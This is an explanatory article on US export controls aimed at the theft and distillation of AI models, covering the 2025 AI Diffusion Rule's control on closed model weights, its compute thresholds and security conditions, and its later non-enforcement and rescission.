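# Export controls and trade measures against the theft and distillation of AI models

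## How trade law can reach an AI model

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments created them for weapons and for dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips from Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the tightening since then as fitful but clear in its direction. Since January 2025 the United States has also tried to extend these controls, along with sanctions and import measures, to the AI models that run on those chips.

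Export law fits AI models awkwardly because it developed around objects that one party ships to another. A model is a file, and a rival can get much of its value without receiving the file.

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights private and sell only the use of the model, mostly through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, post the weights for anyone to download.

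### Copying, distilling and renting

The most direct way to move a model's capability across a border is to move a copy of its weights. An intruder or disloyal employee may steal a copy, or the developer may send one to a data centre abroad in the ordinary course of business. The original stays on the developer's servers in both cases, but after a theft the developer no longer has exclusive control of the model and has no practical way to retrieve the stolen copy.

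A developer can distill a model without access to its weights by sending it prompts and training another model on the responses. The developer can choose prompts that target particular skills. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses for the responses. They can serve as new training examples, or as worked chains of reasoning for the new model to imitate. The stronger model can also filter errors and junk out of a training set, or grade the new model's attempts at a problem so that the new model learns which strategies succeed.

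Much distillation is uncontroversial. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its own premium model into smaller open-weight ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation. CNAS reserves the phrase "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, for the benefit of a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. The technique is the same in both cases, so the definition depends on who is using it and whether the provider agreed. CNAS wants tougher American measures and its phrase reflects that view, but it is hard to dispute its technical point that securing a model's weights does not stop a customer from distilling the model from its answers.

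A company that rents chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre can train its own model without moving the chips or any of the American developer's files. It sends in its own data and code and takes away the trained model. Renting gives it computing power that American controls would stop it from getting by buying the chips. A company can also combine renting with distillation by using distilled answers as training data on the rented machines.

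### What the regulations cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the main American instrument, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their permanent statutory authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law firm Akin Gump (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018). BIS also cites an older statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The State Department controls exports of weapons proper under a separate law.

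Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a transaction needs no licence unless a provision requires one, so the exporter has to check whether any provision does. The official guide, BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, lists five facts for the exporter to check: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons programme.

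The item must first be "subject to the EAR". An item can be a physical product, software or technology, here meaning technical know-how. BIS counts everything located in the United States as subject to the EAR, along with everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Foreign-made goods are also covered if they contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content, as are some foreign goods made with American technology. This category is very broad, but being in it only places an item under BIS's jurisdiction and does little to determine whether a shipment needs a licence.

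Export controls on an item depend first on its classification. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The exporter classifies the item, may ask BIS for a ruling, and is responsible for mistakes. BIS uses the example of gravity meters, classified under 6A007, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, which lists destinations down the side and reasons for control along the top. An X in the destination's row under any of the item's reasons for control means that the exporter needs a licence or an exception. If those cells are empty, the item's classification doesn't require a licence, though other prohibitions may still apply.

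In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for certain closed model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

Trade law can usually reach an AI model even if the model is classified as EAR99, because controls on end use and end user apply to EAR99 items too. End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with the item, classically nuclear or missile work, and end-user controls depend on who the recipient is. Under both, the exporter's knowledge matters, and BIS interprets knowledge broadly. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes how Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design tools to a Chinese customer. BIS alleged that Cadence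 had "reason to know" that the customer was an alias of a blacklisted military university. Cadence pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

BIS chose an end-use control for rented chips. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The licence requirement still applies to the physical chip, but remote users now count as part of the chip's end use.

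### Exceptions and presumptions

A transaction that requires a licence can still go ahead under an individual licence or a licence exception, which is a standing permission for any transaction that meets its conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule, preserved in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contained an exception for limited yearly quantities of chips per customer. Exceptions mainly lift controls on items and seldom permit transactions that involve a prohibited end use or end user.

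An exporter without a licence exception must apply to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. BIS may apply a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome, or it may review applications case by case without that presumption. A change of policy can therefore open or close a trade without changing any licence requirement. BIS made such a change for some advanced chips bound for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Miller & Chevalier report that exporters who meet security, testing and production criteria now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

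### Exports that stay at home, and files outside the rules

An export in the ordinary sense is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing a file abroad. BIS's *Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in San Francisco can therefore export to China by showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, provided the engineer is not a US permanent resident. Under BIS's *Release*, technology can be released through a conversation or through an inspection that reveals it.

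The deemed-export definition excludes object code, the compiled form in which ordinary software runs. If model weights are technology, as the 2025 control classified them, a developer might need a licence before some of its own staff could see them. It would not need one if the weights are more like object code.

Distillation is hard to reach with export controls. The weights, which are the obvious item to control, never leave the server. The model's answers do, but BIS excludes from the EAR information that falls outside its definition of technology. An answer that explained how to make a controlled product could still be an export. It is much harder to describe millions of answers to ordinary questions about mathematics and programming that way, even if together they teach a rival model a great deal. A government that wants to stop distillation through trade law therefore needs another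 basis for control, most likely the customer's identity.

Published information is a larger, deliberate gap. *Published*, a definition in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting them on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. There are exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine tool produce a firearm, but none for AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, relies on the same provision to explain why published open-source code is not subject to the EAR.

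By the same reasoning, an open-weight model is outside the rules as soon as its developer posts it for unrestricted download, however capable it is. A developer whose terms forbid users to pass the weights on has a weaker case, since the definition requires free dissemination. Even after publication, US persons still may not support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, whether or not the software they use is public. Otherwise, the exclusion limits export controls to closed models, and a developer can end those controls by choosing to publish its model.

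### Blacklists, letters and sanctions

BIS and the Treasury have several other tools, which matter because they can single out a company or follow a product overseas.

The Entity List names foreign parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. To supply a listed party with the items specified in its entry, a supplier needs a licence, and BIS's *Entity List* guidance rules out licence exceptions unless the entry allows them. The list restricts supply to a listed company but does not stop Americans from buying its products or downloading its model.

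BIS can notify a named company by is-informed letter that specified transactions now need a licence, without first publishing a rule. Under BIS's end-use provisions, a company that receives such notice must halt even goods already in transit until it has a licence.

Foreign direct product rules extend US controls to items made abroad with American technology or equipment. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under one of these rules, according to Miller & Chevalier. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had used US-derived equipment and components to produce sensors and car software in Germany, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users.

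The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control imposes blocking sanctions, mainly under IEEPA. They freeze a party's assets under US jurisdiction and bar US persons from dealing with it, whether in goods, services or payments. Without Treasury authorisation, a blocked company could not lawfully hold a paid account with an American AI provider, whether or not the model's answers counted as an "item" under export control rules.

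All of these measures can restrict what a foreign party obtains from the United States or through American technology. Import measures apply to what comes into the country, and include tariffs, product bans and rules against Chinese models on government devices. An export control is meant to keep a rival from acquiring a capability, and it works only if a supplier, such as a chip maker or a cloud company, is within reach of American law. An import measure usually arrives after the rival has the capability. The rival keeps the model but can lose American customers, and so some of the reward for copying. Import measures can also put pressure on third countries. In its November 2026 rule, BIS lists import restrictions among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion of the chip controls. Import measures are harder to enforce against a model itself, at least when its weights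 are open, because a download does not pass through customs.

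## The 2025 US control on closed model weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, for which it set a worldwide licence requirement and, for most countries that were not close partners, quotas running to 2027. The rule also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the rule as groundwork for controls on frontier models as well as on the computing power used to create them.

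The weights control never took practical effect. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, then told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text is still worth studying because any later control on weights will face the same choices BIS did about which models are advanced enough to control and who can be trusted with a copy.

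### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS started from a 2024 assessment by the US intelligence community that AI models could support advanced military systems and cyberattacks, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. It chose to control model weights because a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, which makes them harder to control usefully, while the weights take vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for months to produce. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon.

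Chip controls would make it hard for a rival to train its own advanced model, and the weights control was meant to stop it from getting someone else's. BIS worried more about weights than chips in one respect, because a thief can copy a file and instantly send it anywhere in the world. A single diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of all the model's capabilities. BIS thought some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country.

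BIS still wanted to let developers store American models abroad. They might need copies there to serve foreign customers well, and BIS considered American leadership in the AI market a security interest in itself. It therefore regulated who could store the weights and where, but left foreigners free to use the models through apps and APIs.

### Counting operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" (weights) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", unless one of the exclusions below applied. Operations were the arithmetic steps in the initial training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning the model for a particular purpose. Collecting and cleaning the data did not count.

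BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for capability, since for a given architecture more training computation generally produces a better model. The measure is also practical because developers budget their operations before training starts, so they know early whether the model will be controlled. BIS conceded that better measures might emerge.

The rule contains its own derivation of the count, using a network with a single layer. If the layer has I inputs and O outputs, it has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces of data cost

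operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, N is roughly the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so BIS would not have required a licence for its weights under 4E091. The developer would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Now take a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

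6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

If its developer kept the weights private, this model would have been controlled.

The threshold is based on training computation, which is only loosely related to a model's size. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is roughly the number used per token. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need only about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the threshold.

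BIS set the threshold just above the amount of training computation most of the industry had used. Models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. It expected the next generation to be markedly more dangerous. It also noted that leading developers were increasing their training computation several-fold each year. Even at a threefold yearly increase, a developer whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold within a year.

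### Open models and the moving threshold

4E091 did not cover open-weight models, however much computation went into them, because published technology was generally excluded. BIS also defended this as policy. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open weights, since small companies had built translation software on them and independent researchers could test the models for dangers. BIS relied here on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, which recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later.

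BIS tied the control on closed models to the progress of open ones. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. To estimate that number, BIS would judge capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks and assume the most efficient published training methods. The threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

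If a company posted an open model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match by the best published methods, the trillion-parameter model in the example, at 1.2 × 10^26, would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free. It also provided that the figure for the open model would not fall as training methods improved, so an exempt model would not become controlled later because someone had published a more efficient algorithm.

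The test was still a count of operations, which doesn't quite match BIS's explanation in the preamble that the exemption covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. Under the regulatory text, a closed model more powerful than every open model could still be exempt if its developer had secret methods that reduced the computation needed. BIS itself cited such methods as one reason closed models were ahead. A developer could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

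Fine-tuning needed its own rule, since a company might download an open model, train it a good deal further and keep the result private. BIS left such a model uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two figures: 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best open model. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25. The figure in the control list entry is exactly a quarter of 10^26, which suggests that the preamble has a slip.)

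This allowance made little difference in January 2025. A company that began with an open model trained on 3.8 × 10^25 operations could add another 6.2 × 10^25 before the total reached 10^26. The allowance would have mattered once open models approached that threshold. If matching the best open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 3 × 10^25 operations of training to that model and keep the result private without coming under the control.

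A controlled closed model was different. Its fine-tuned versions stayed controlled, because the later training only added to the count.

### Who could hold a copy

BIS required a licence to export 4E091 weights to any country, re-export them between foreign countries, or transfer them within a foreign country. How BIS treated a transfer depended mostly on the recipient's nationality. BIS listed 18 partners besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose them because their governments worked to prevent diversion and companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that suited American interests. Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were not on the list.

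| Recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent | Recipient's location | Treatment of 4E091 weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed partner | Anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 | Licence exception, subject to security conditions |
| United States or a listed partner | Macau or Country Group D:5 | No exception; individual licence needed |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere abroad | Individual licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

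The exception, called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, allowed an American developer to place its weights in its own data centre in Brazil. To give them to a Brazilian cloud company, the developer needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse, even if the company received them at an office in London.

BIS described its review policy inconsistently. In one part of the preamble it stated a presumption of denial for every license application involving these weights, and in another a presumption of approval for the listed partners. The binding text applied the presumption of denial to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The difference would have mattered little for most allied companies, since they could use the exception without applying for a license.

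BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country. A San Francisco developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence. It was unclear whether contractors qualified, and employees of Chinese-owned companies did not.

### Guards, rate limits and background checks

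To use the exception, an exporter had to make sure the recipient kept the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements. BIS wrote these requirements for "validated end users", the data centre operators that it would approve in advance to receive chips, and then applied them to anyone who held weights under the exception. Holders had until 15 January 2026 to comply.

Much of the list, preserved in AGORA's copy of the rule, set demanding standards for ordinary data centre security. The facility had to meet the standard that federal agencies use for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS allowed no windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

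The staff requirements were aimed mainly at China. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and run a programme to detect insider threats. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country could not have unescorted access. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra checks.

BIS tried to make the weights slow to steal through requirements specific to AI. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them, work out how fast each one needed to send data out, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate was still high enough for someone to steal the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API secured against model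 extraction.

A rough calculation shows how strict this was. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so stealing all the weights in that time would take about 127 kilobytes a second, far less than an ordinary home broadband connection carries. Nearly any useful connection to the machines would therefore have had to be a narrow API.

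Validated operators also needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the listed partners, or to rent chips to a company from elsewhere to train one. They could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. BIS said that none of the conditions on validated operators prevented anyone from deliberately publishing weights.

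### Models made abroad

A developer could easily have avoided a control limited to American weights by training its model in Abu Dhabi or Paris and exporting it from there. BIS therefore added a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l) of the EAR, which extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced entirely outside the United States.

Foreign direct product rules were designed for factories, so the weights had to be the product of a "plant", or of a "major component" of a plant, outside the United States. For an AI model, the plant is in effect a data centre, and BIS said it would treat the chips and servers as major components. If those components were advanced computing items subject to the EAR, and the resulting model met the definition of 4E091, its weights were subject to the EAR whatever their destination. Since BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced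 chips produced with American technology, the rule covered nearly anyone training frontier models.

A developer whose weights fell under US jurisdiction did not always need an individual licence. A French company that trained a closed model in France on American-designed chips, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, could have sent the weights to a German company under the same exception as an American developer, with the same security conditions. To send them to an Indian company, it would have had to apply to BIS for a licence and expect a refusal. It could have published the weights without permission from BIS.

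The rule was stricter for developers outside the listed partners. An Emirati company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to give the weights to another Emirati company nearby, even if no American had worked on the model. BIS argued that a foreign-made model could help a weapons programme just as much as an American one. The weights also stayed controlled after further training on other hardware or compression by quantization, which stores each number less precisely.

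The same rule formally covered a Chinese developer that trained a closed model on American-designed chips, but BIS would have struggled to detect a transfer of the weights inside China, let alone prevent it.

### Red flag 28

Weights could also leave the United States after a lawful domestic sale. A foreign-owned company could rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a model in Virginia, and receive the finished weights there through its American subsidiary. No export had occurred at that point, but the subsidiary was likely to send the weights to its parent next.

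BIS responded by adding red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists circumstances that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead. The flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the listed partners. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that otherwise the provider might have "aided and abetted" a violation.

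This was a light duty by the standards of export control. The provider could still take the job, and BIS did not tell it to hold the weights until a licence arrived. The flag would have come up rarely, because few customers could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and it would have been easy to notice, because a provider can estimate the size of a run from the chips and hours it bills. The weakness was that a customer planning to send the weights to its parent in secret could deny any plan to export them, although a provider with other reasons for suspicion could not safely rely on that denial.

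### What a licence can do about a thief

Theft was central to BIS's argument for the control, but a licence requirement is unlikely to deter someone who breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model, since they are already committing crimes under other laws. The control could therefore have worked against theft only indirectly, through people who lawfully held the weights beforehand or people who dealt with the copy afterwards.

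The effect on lawful holders was the more valuable of the two. The licence requirement let BIS demand rate limits, guards and vetting in exchange for permission to hold weights abroad. These measures would have made theft significantly harder for a burglar or a disloyal technician. The presumption of denial also kept copies from companies that BIS trusted less, which left fewer places to steal them from.

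However, these duties were tied to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not seek approval as a validated operator had no security duty under this control. Its headquarters was an obvious target, because it housed the people who built the model and probably the best copies of it. A thief deterred by the security at the Brazilian data centre could target the headquarters instead. The waiver for permanent employees meant that BIS did not vet the developer's own staff either. These were sensible limits for an export agency, but they left developers to decide how well to protect the most important copies.

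The control would have changed the legal status of a stolen copy. Without their own entry on the control list, closed weights would generally be EAR99, and sending a stolen file to an ordinary Chinese company might not have broken any export rule. Under 4E091, sending it would have been an unlicensed export. The copy would have remained subject to the EAR wherever it went, so each later transfer to another company or country would have needed a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused.

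Companies that handled the copy could then also be liable. One of the EAR's general prohibitions, which predates the AI Diffusion Rule, forbids people to buy, store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. A cloud company in Malaysia that knowingly hosted stolen weights would have risked penalties, and possibly its supply of American chips. That could matter a good deal to a thief who wanted to sell access to the model openly.

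The control would matter much less to a thief who wanted to use the model in private. A Chinese intelligence agency could run the weights in its own data centre, and it has no American licence that could be revoked. A commercial host would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know what the file was, and model weights look much like any other large file of numbers. Red flag 28 did not help hosts recognise such files, because it concerned training a model rather than running one supplied by a customer. A thief might also have been able to free the weights from the control by posting them publicly, because the EAR's exclusion for published technology depends on whether the public can get it freely, and its wording does not clearly require the owner's consent.

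Licensing works far better on voluntary transfers. A developer is identifiable and has a business to protect, so it will normally ask BIS for permission before opening a data centre in India, licensing its weights to a cloud company in the Gulf or selling a copy to a foreign ministry. BIS can then refuse or set conditions. The licence requirement could also have stopped a transfer that suited both companies but left the weights badly protected.

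This trade may have been small. BIS itself assessed that developers held their most advanced weights closely, so few of them were giving copies to outsiders. For the largest American companies, the main effect would probably have been on where they put their servers and who owned the buildings. The control seems unlikely to have been much of a barrier to a capable foreign intelligence service. A better justification for the control is that it gave BIS a way to demand good security at sites abroad before developers had spread copies around the world.

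### Distillation stayed outside

The rule did not cover distillation. BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs, and presented continued worldwide access as an advantage of its approach. A foreign company could have distilled a model far above the threshold through the model's API without needing a licence under the rule. The rule did require people who held weights under its conditions to secure some APIs against extraction, but this requirement did not limit who could be a customer or what customers could do with the answers.

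BIS addressed models trained on other models' output in its rules for counting training operations. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

Suppose a developer trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, and 2 trillion of those tokens came from the closed trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Generating them took 4 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the larger model took 1.2 × 10^26. The total is about 1.3 × 10^26, so the small model would have been controlled, although its own training used only a twentieth of the threshold. Counting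 the larger model's operations kept a developer from compressing a controlled model into a small one and exporting the small one freely.

The same provision would seldom have applied to a company distilling a rival's model through an API. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1 percent of 12 trillion and far below the 10 percent mark. A company that passed 10 percent could still have avoided the control by publishing its weights, as DeepSeek does with its models. If the published model had become the best open one in the world, it could also have raised the threshold for everyone else, so that some closed American models were no longer controlled.

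## How the weights control was withdrawn

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later and introduced new chip controls at the same time, but it has not replaced the control on model weights.

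### Complaints about chips

BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, but none of these complaints was specific to weights.

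Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies in the months before the announcement. The quotas were the obvious grievance for countries in the middle tier, because they limited how many advanced chips those countries could receive. A government planning new data centres would have felt the effect of that limit long before it noticed the rules on closed weights.

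The companies quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* were also concerned about chips and market share. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had argued that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership. Lisa Su, the chief executive of its competitor AMD, told a Senate committee that the company was happy to see the rule go and wanted simple rules that allies could apply. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same committee that "winning diffusion" was a better aim than stopping it, but that some guardrails were still needed. Although OpenAI had closed weights of its own, Altman was talking about getting the world to use American AI in general.

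### The case against the weights control

The weights control attracted less attention. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) calls the policing of weights on servers around the world "a classic central-planning overreach". There are better objections than this one, which is more a complaint than an argument.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was bound to become outdated. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a January 2025 model that took 10^26 operations with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. The developer could then send the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091. As training budgets grew, more and more closed models would also have crossed the threshold, including some that were no longer remarkable.

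A defender of the control can reply that BIS was free to revise the figure, and that with a fixed number developers could at least know before training whether they would need a licence. Rivals can also probably train a capability themselves once it takes little compute, so missing it would have mattered less than the arithmetic suggests.

DeepSeek provided a harder test almost at once. It posted the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule's publication, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule's own formula, V3 took

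6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, or about 3 percent of the threshold. A closed American model of the same design would have needed no licence under 4E091. A foreign company refused a copy of a controlled model could also download R1 instead.

BIS had anticipated strong open models and exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. This exemption worked badly for an open model as efficient as R1, because BIS was to calculate this number assuming the best published training methods, and DeepSeek had published many of its own. A developer using those methods could match R1 with a small fraction of 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. An inefficient developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model no better than R1 would still have needed a licence to export it, even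 though anyone could download R1 for free.

This anomaly probably mattered little in practice. A developer that used DeepSeek's methods with thirty times the computation would normally get a much better model, the kind BIS wanted to keep from rivals. The more general objection is that the control could protect only the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones, which may be just a few months. Defenders can answer that even a few months may matter if the new capability is, for example, finding software flaws that others need time to repair.

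American developers could also have lost business abroad because of the control. For example, an Indian bank that has to keep its customers' data on its own machines could not use an American model through an API, and BIS would have presumed against a licence to give it a copy. The bank could run DeepSeek's model without needing permission. The presumption of denial also conflicted with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, Miller & Chevalier report, called for exporting the full American "technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Under the text still in the regulations, companies from most of those countries could expect BIS to refuse them controlled weights.

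The defence of the rule is that most foreign customers did not need a copy of the model, because the rule still let them use it through an API. BIS could have reviewed applications from the bank and similar customers case by case, as it began to do for some advanced chips in January 2026.

Most of these objections are therefore better arguments for amending the control than for abolishing it. The best argument for abolition is that BIS would have had to maintain complicated rules for a trade that was probably small. But those rules also secured the copies that developers kept abroad.

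### Eighteen months on the books

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026, and BIS repeatedly postponed its removal. A 2025 regulatory agenda entry, listed in the Federal Register (2025) record for the rule, was already titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to finish the removal by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, 30 September. BIS removed the rule seven weeks after that date.

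Meanwhile, it was unclear how much of export law BIS had suspended. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces part of the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved an older licence requirement to a different section of the EAR. Since November 2023, that requirement had applied to advanced chips sent anywhere in the world if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, another D:5 country or Macau. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

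BIS (2026) responded on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. It said that the chip requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that exporters should continue to seek licences. By the same reasoning, BIS was not enforcing any part of the weights control, because there was no earlier requirement specific to weights.

BIS could decide not to bring cases, but it was less clear whether it could suspend a whole regulation by press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren put a version of this question to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can disapprove them.

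The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress could not yet review it and the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. But GAO found that the refusal to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule.

GAO distinguished Commerce's non-enforcement from ordinary enforcement discretion, such as a decision to prosecute some offences more vigorously. In 2024 GAO had considered a twelve-month period in which the Education Department did not penalise student borrowers for missed payments. The borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, so their obligations had not changed. Commerce, however, was acting as if the licence requirements for chips and weights no longer existed. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement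 would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the policy was an internal matter.

Six days later, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*. In past disputes the Senate has treated this step as the start of the period for a fast-track vote of disapproval. Striking down the non-enforcement policy would have required a successful vote and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The decision did not oblige BIS to start bringing cases.

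Withdrawing the control by announcement, without a repeal, made exporters' legal position more awkward. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, particularly those involving covered model weights. The government has five years to pursue an export violation. If a developer sent controlled weights to a Brazilian cloud company in June 2025 without a licence, the government could bring a case until June 2030, nearly a year and a half into the next presidential term. The cloud company might also be liable under General Prohibition 10, which bans knowingly handling illegal exports. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably say they had relied on BIS's announcement. That seems a good defence, but a licence or a repeal would have been safer.

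### The formal removal

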